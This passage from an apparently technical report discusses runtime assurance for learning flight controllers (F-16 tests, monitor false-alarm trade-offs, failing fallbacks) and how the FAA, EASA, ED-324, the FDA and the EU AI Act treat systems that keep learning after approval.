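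The best evidence from a full-size aircraft comes from a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The software predicted what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback, a level 180-degree turn. It then mixed the two commands:

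$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin along the predicted manoeuvre, and $\beta$ sets how late the software intervenes. The pilot has nearly full control when the margin is large, and the fallback has full control when it is zero. The software enforced the g-limits more simply, by capping the command.

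The team counted all 14 tests as successes, although the measured g-force overshot its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the actuators lagged behind the command. The design model treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind, so successful flights provide evidence beyond the proof. A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a bad learner, but a learner might find failures no pilot would think of.

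Engineers can also run a monitor without letting it intervene. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran monitors in "shadow mode" on a satellite controlled by a neural network, recording how they would have responded. This is a safe way to count false alarms, but it can't show that the handover works.

### False alarms and detection delay

Every monitor needs a threshold, and lowering it lets the monitor catch failures sooner but also causes more false alarms. Yerramalla measured this trade-off for the DCS monitors with ROC curves, which plot how many real divergences a detector catches against how many false alarms it raises.

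Suppose a monitor computes a number 20 times a second. In normal flight the number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and after a failure it varies around 3. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, the choices are:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in normal flight | Average time to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 per minute | 0.06 s |
| 3 | 1.6 per minute | 0.1 s |
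| 4 | 2.3 per hour | 0.3 s |
| 5 | 1 every 48 hours | 2.2 s |

Even the last row may not be good enough. If the real failure happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms for each true one. Pilots would soon learn to ignore it. If each alarm instead triggers the fallback automatically, an unnecessary handover must be harmless at any point in the flight. And 2.2 seconds is 44 steps at this control rate, when three extra steps were already too many in the example above.

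*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar trade-off when varying how far ahead a monitor looks. The monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but raised the false rejection rate on fault-free runs from 0.01 at one step to 0.08 at four and 0.11 at six. The paper prefers four steps. Its success rates on those runs, 0.83 and 0.67, look like five and four out of six, so there were probably too few runs to rank the settings by success.

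*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a way to monitor a random version of a Lyapunov function, which has to fall on average but may rise by chance. A single rise therefore does not prove a failure, and a monitor that tests every sample separately will eventually raise a false alarm. The paper's method keeps the probability of any false alarm over the whole run below a chosen limit. It gives no such guarantee for missed failures, so its accuracy in detecting them has to be measured in experiments.

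### When the fallback can't fly the aircraft

A robot on the ground can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and its fallback controller may not work after damage. If damage reduces the actuator in the example plant to a twentieth of its normal effect, the fallback's gain of 0.8 acts like 0.04, and the state grows by 16 percent per step even from a tiny deviation. A learner with a gain between 4 and 44 could still stabilise the plant for $|x|$ below 0.25, but the monitor would switch to the fallback only when the state passed 3.33, too late for either controller to recover.

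Tightening the monitor could make this worse. After a failure, the Lyapunov-like functions spike and the confidence band is widest, because the network has only begun to learn. A switch that disconnected the network in response would remove the correction just when a damaged aircraft needed it. If the aircraft were healthy but had a bad sensor, however, the same signals might be a very good reason to disconnect the network.

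Switching correctly requires checking whether the fallback can still control the aircraft. Engineers could store several fallbacks for failures they foresee, but this has the same limits as gain scheduling. They could also let the fallback update its own model, as Real-DRL does, but an adaptive fallback needs its own evidence. If damage leaves no verified controller able to fly the aircraft, runtime assurance has no safe controller to switch to, and the case for keeping the learner in control depends on its test performance.

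## What regulators accept in aviation, medicine and other sectors

An authority that certifies a system with a neural network could approve one version of the network, a bounded set of future changes, or the learning process itself. Aviation authorities currently approve individual versions. The US medical regulator also approves some changes in advance, and the European Union's AI Act has provisions for systems that keep learning after they are sold.

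### The FAA's learned and learning systems

The first version of the FAA's roadmap, from July 2024, treats fixed-weight networks much like other equipment. The developer produces the safety evidence during design, and the FAA accepts one version. The developer then monitors that version in service under the same programme that covers the rest of the aircraft. The developer can train a new version on data from service, but that version needs its own assurance, which limits how often the developer can update the network.

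The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for systems that use neural networks. The regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. The more detailed software guidance fits less well because it calls for developers to trace each part of the software to a requirement. Developers can't explain the purpose of an individual weight among thousands, even when they can explain the purpose of the whole network.

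In its roadmap, the FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of an online learner, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. It calls this a research topic and gives it a lower priority. In 2024 it expected methods for this to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, but thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical fixed networks might be possible in three to five years.

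The roadmap suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would not be enough by itself, because a learner that updates 20 times a second would change its weights 7.2 million times between inspections held every 100 flight hours. Another safeguard, such as an enforced limit on the weights, would have to cover the time between inspections.

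The FAA also planned research on runtime assurance for fixed networks, and one of its questions is why a backup that guarantees safe performance isn't the primary system. One good reason can be speed. In the robot experiments by Mao and colleagues, the fallback was safe but slower than the full system. The question is harder to answer for a damaged aircraft, because its backup may no longer guarantee safe performance.

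The FAA wants to gain experience with less critical uses first. Aviation safety assessments assign each function one of five design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. On a small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA considers that level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control. It might therefore approve a neural flight controller for a small drone long before it would approve one for an airliner.

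The roadmap never mentions Lyapunov methods, though it lists research into formal and numerical methods. It doesn't rule out a company submitting a stability proof as part of its evidence, but it doesn't indicate how much such a proof would count.

### A standard for models trained before release

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main project is a standard called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. According to their presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only "non-adaptive" models that developers train offline with supervision, and it limits airborne uses to level C or below.

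The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The web page of the committee's European half, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, and a second issue is meant to cover more techniques.

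The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that learns online doesn't fit this description, because it could be correct when qualified and incorrect an hour later. SAE International and EUROCAE present the exclusion of online learning and the limit on criticality as ways to reduce risk. An authority applying the standard would therefore approve one fixed version of a model.

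EUROCAE also says on its page that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This is misleading for the frozen models covered by the first issue, which are deterministic, as the FAA says in its roadmap.

The development process in the draft looks like a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers write requirements, collect data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they build that model into the aircraft's software and hardware and verify the result. de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), apply the process to a hypothetical camera system for aerial refuelling. (European military aircraft are outside the civil agency's rules, but national authorities often adapt civil standards.)

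The example network finds the aircraft that is about to receive fuel, and the safety assessment puts it at level D. Its requirements cover two aircraft types, the F-15 and the F-16, in clear or cloudy skies over sea or desert. The developers turn these limits into data requirements. In the training set and most of the test sets, 30 percent of the images must show only F-15s, 30 percent only F-16s, 30 percent both, and 10 percent neither. Four lighting conditions, such as "sunny morning" and "cloudy afternoon", must each make up a quarter of the images. No image may appear in more than one data set.

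An online learner has no natural end to the first V. If the refuelling network learned in service to recognise a third type of aircraft, no requirement would describe that behaviour and no test set would cover it.

The process also depends on how well the data requirements are written. In this example, the developers sort images by lighting condition using only average brightness. Desert usually looks brighter than sea, so a cloudy scene over desert could pass for a sunny one over water. Average brightness may not separate morning from afternoon either. A data set could therefore appear to meet the quotas while lacking one of the conditions.

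### Europe: learning without labels, but not in service

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published much more detailed guidance than the FAA's roadmap. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is 283 pages long. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning if the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes online learning. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when setting the terms for a particular certification project.

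Regulators can consistently accept unsupervised learning while excluding online learning, because the first means training on unlabelled data and the second means continuing to learn in service. Suppose engineers train a maintenance monitor on unlabelled vibration readings, and it forms two groups centred on 2 and 10, with the border halfway between them at 6. The engineers inspect some of the parts, find that the lower group is healthy and the upper one worn, and freeze the monitor. An assessor can then test it on parts whose condition is known, and it will always classify a reading of 7 as worn.

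Now suppose the monitor keeps learning by moving the nearest centre a tenth of the way towards each new reading. As a part wears, its reading rises from 2 by 0.01 per flight, and the healthy centre follows about 0.1 behind. When the reading reaches 7, the healthy centre is at about 6.9, so the monitor still reports a healthy part. It won't report wear until the reading passes about 9.9. The assessor's test results were correct for the version tested but don't apply to this one.

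Unsupervised learning still gets a stricter limit than supervised learning. These are the airborne levels that each document initially allows:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Draft ED-324/ARP6983, supervised | EASA 2024, supervised | EASA 2024, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | no | no | no |
| B | Hazardous | no | no | no |
| C | Major | yes | yes | no |
| D | Minor | yes | yes | yes |

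(Air traffic systems use other scales, on which the draft standard goes one level higher than EASA.)

One reason EASA gives for the stricter limit is that methods for generalisation bounds are less mature without labels. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data. If a supervised model is wrong on 2 percent of 1,000 independent test examples, the formula mentioned earlier puts its true error rate below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For an unsupervised model, similar statistics can limit how far new data will lie from the nearest cluster centre, but limiting how often the grouping is wrong requires someone to supply the correct groups.

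In EASA's definition of unsupervised learning, the cost function indicates whether the model has converged to a stable solution. As with the F-15's DCS, convergence is weak evidence that the solution is right.

The limits also mean that freezing a network is not enough to get it approved. A network that did the same job on an airliner as the F-15's network would probably be at level A or B, where neither document yet accepts machine learning.

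EASA adds that developers should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning constituent, its term for a model and the processing around it. In conventional designs, an item can sometimes have a lower level if an independent backup contains its failures. Runtime assurance is appealing largely because a certified fallback should make the network itself less critical. How much the fallback could still lower the network's assurance level would depend on whether the fallback counts as part of the constituent.

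### What EASA means by stable

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the evidence that EASA asks for in its concept paper, including quantified generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain. The 2026 paper adds that testing alone can't provide this evidence. The verifiers described earlier could supply part of what testing can't.

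Here, however, "stable" means that a small change in a trained model's input causes only a small change in its output, which is not Lyapunov's meaning. The small example network and its reversed copy pass this test equally well, since neither output ever changes by more than 0.8 times the change in input. Yet the original returns the example plant to zero, while the copy drives it away.

A Lyapunov proof alone would therefore not satisfy this objective, and satisfying the objective would not show that the loop is stable. The proof belongs with the evidence about the whole control system, where engineers already have to show that a conventional controller is stable.

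### EASA's formal proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which turns the guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, again for supervised and unsupervised learning. de Cacqueray and colleagues report that EASA planned to begin with "soft law" of this kind instead of binding rules. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would connect the specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation.

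Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Developers must retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation website, the exclusion is in DS.AI.010, the clause that defines the scope of the specifications.

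If a specification doesn't cover online learning but doesn't forbid it either, a company can still ask the authority for special terms and try to show an equal level of safety. EASA's statement to Halldale suggests that such a request would have little chance at present.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. On 3 June 2026, it had released a draft third issue of the concept paper. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. In the announcement, EASA doesn't list online learning among the additions.

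Regulators can cover reinforcement learning without accepting learning in flight. A developer can let a controller learn by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it, and then verify it like any other fixed network. The Cessna Citation controller learned to fly the aircraft during test flights, so it would need a different kind of approval.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

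The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, from December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing its performance and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. The guidance recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and that keep the device within its intended use.

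Suppose a device detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and its maker expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. The plan could allow retraining on images from that scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 92 percent of the cases in an independent test set. If it does, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new application. If the maker also wants the device to detect tumours, it has to apply to the FDA again.

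The test has to compare each version with a fixed requirement. If the plan only required each new version to be no more than 1 percentage point worse than the one it replaces, ten updates could lower a device's performance from 95 percent to 85 percent without breaking the rule.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that a version that is too inaccurate will pass its test by luck. Suppose each such version has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the maker tests 20 of them, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A maker that updates twice a year can handle this with larger test sets and stricter thresholds. For a network that changes several times a second, nobody could collect enough independent test cases to check every update this way.

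The checks also need correct answers to compare against, even if the learning doesn't. For the X-ray device, doctors have to establish those answers, which in some areas of medicine aren't available until weeks after the scan.

Under such a plan, the regulator approves a device and a bounded set of changes to it. The plan resembles the certified regions of weight space described earlier, but it limits the purpose, procedure and test results of an update, not the weights. The guidance doesn't require a Lyapunov proof, which would make little sense for a device that analyzes a scan and doesn't control anything.

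The FDA's guidance allows for devices that learn in service. The agency asks manufacturers to state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether all devices will receive the same update or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. But an authorised plan is weak evidence that a device learns continuously, because the manufacturer can also use the plan to release a new version, trained offline, every few months. The FDA noted when it first proposed this approach in 2019 that the AI devices it had authorised typically had locked algorithms. It is unclear whether any authorised device now changes its own weights continuously.

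The FAA's roadmap could allow something similar, since it says that assurance methods should include "sufficient and proportional" ways to assure a revision. An agreed protocol for routine retraining could meet that aim without requiring the FAA to approve learning in flight.

### The EU AI Act and systems that learn after sale

The EU's AI Act is a general law that places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Unlike the aviation documents, it explicitly provides for systems that keep learning after sale.

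Article 15 requires the developer to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it learns from later. The developer must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Suppose a recruitment system ranks applicants from two equally able groups and learns from who gets an interview. At first, 60 percent of the interviews go to the first group, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If recruiters mostly call people near the top of the list, each round could increase the imbalance. If each round squares the odds, the first group's share rises from 60 percent to 69, 84 and then 96. The system predicts who will be interviewed more accurately each round, so a check on how well it fits its data would show steady improvement.

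Under Article 43, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes.

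As in the FDA's plans, the assessment covers a bounded set of changes. The AI Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe them. Nobody can list the future weights of an online learner, so a provider would probably have to describe limits on its behavior. For the learned gain in the earlier example, the provider could state in the documentation that the software keeps $g$ between 0.3 and 2.1. It could then submit the common Lyapunov function for that range as evidence that the loop stays stable however the learner changes $g$ within those limits.

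That would be a natural use of a Lyapunov proof, but the Act doesn't require one or guarantee that one would be accepted. A statement such as "the system will improve with use" would be much harder to assess because it rules nothing out. For many high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside authority.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the original timetable, as given in a November 2025 proposal published by the Council of the EU, most of the high-risk provisions would apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. The proposal sought to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

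Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules for AI safety components must take account of the Act's technical requirements, which EASA cites as the reason for NPA 2025-07. These requirements include Article 15 and its provision on feedback loops, but not Article 43, which is in a different section. Regulators writing EU aviation rules therefore have to consider the risks of continued learning, but they don't have to adopt the Act's procedure for approving planned changes.
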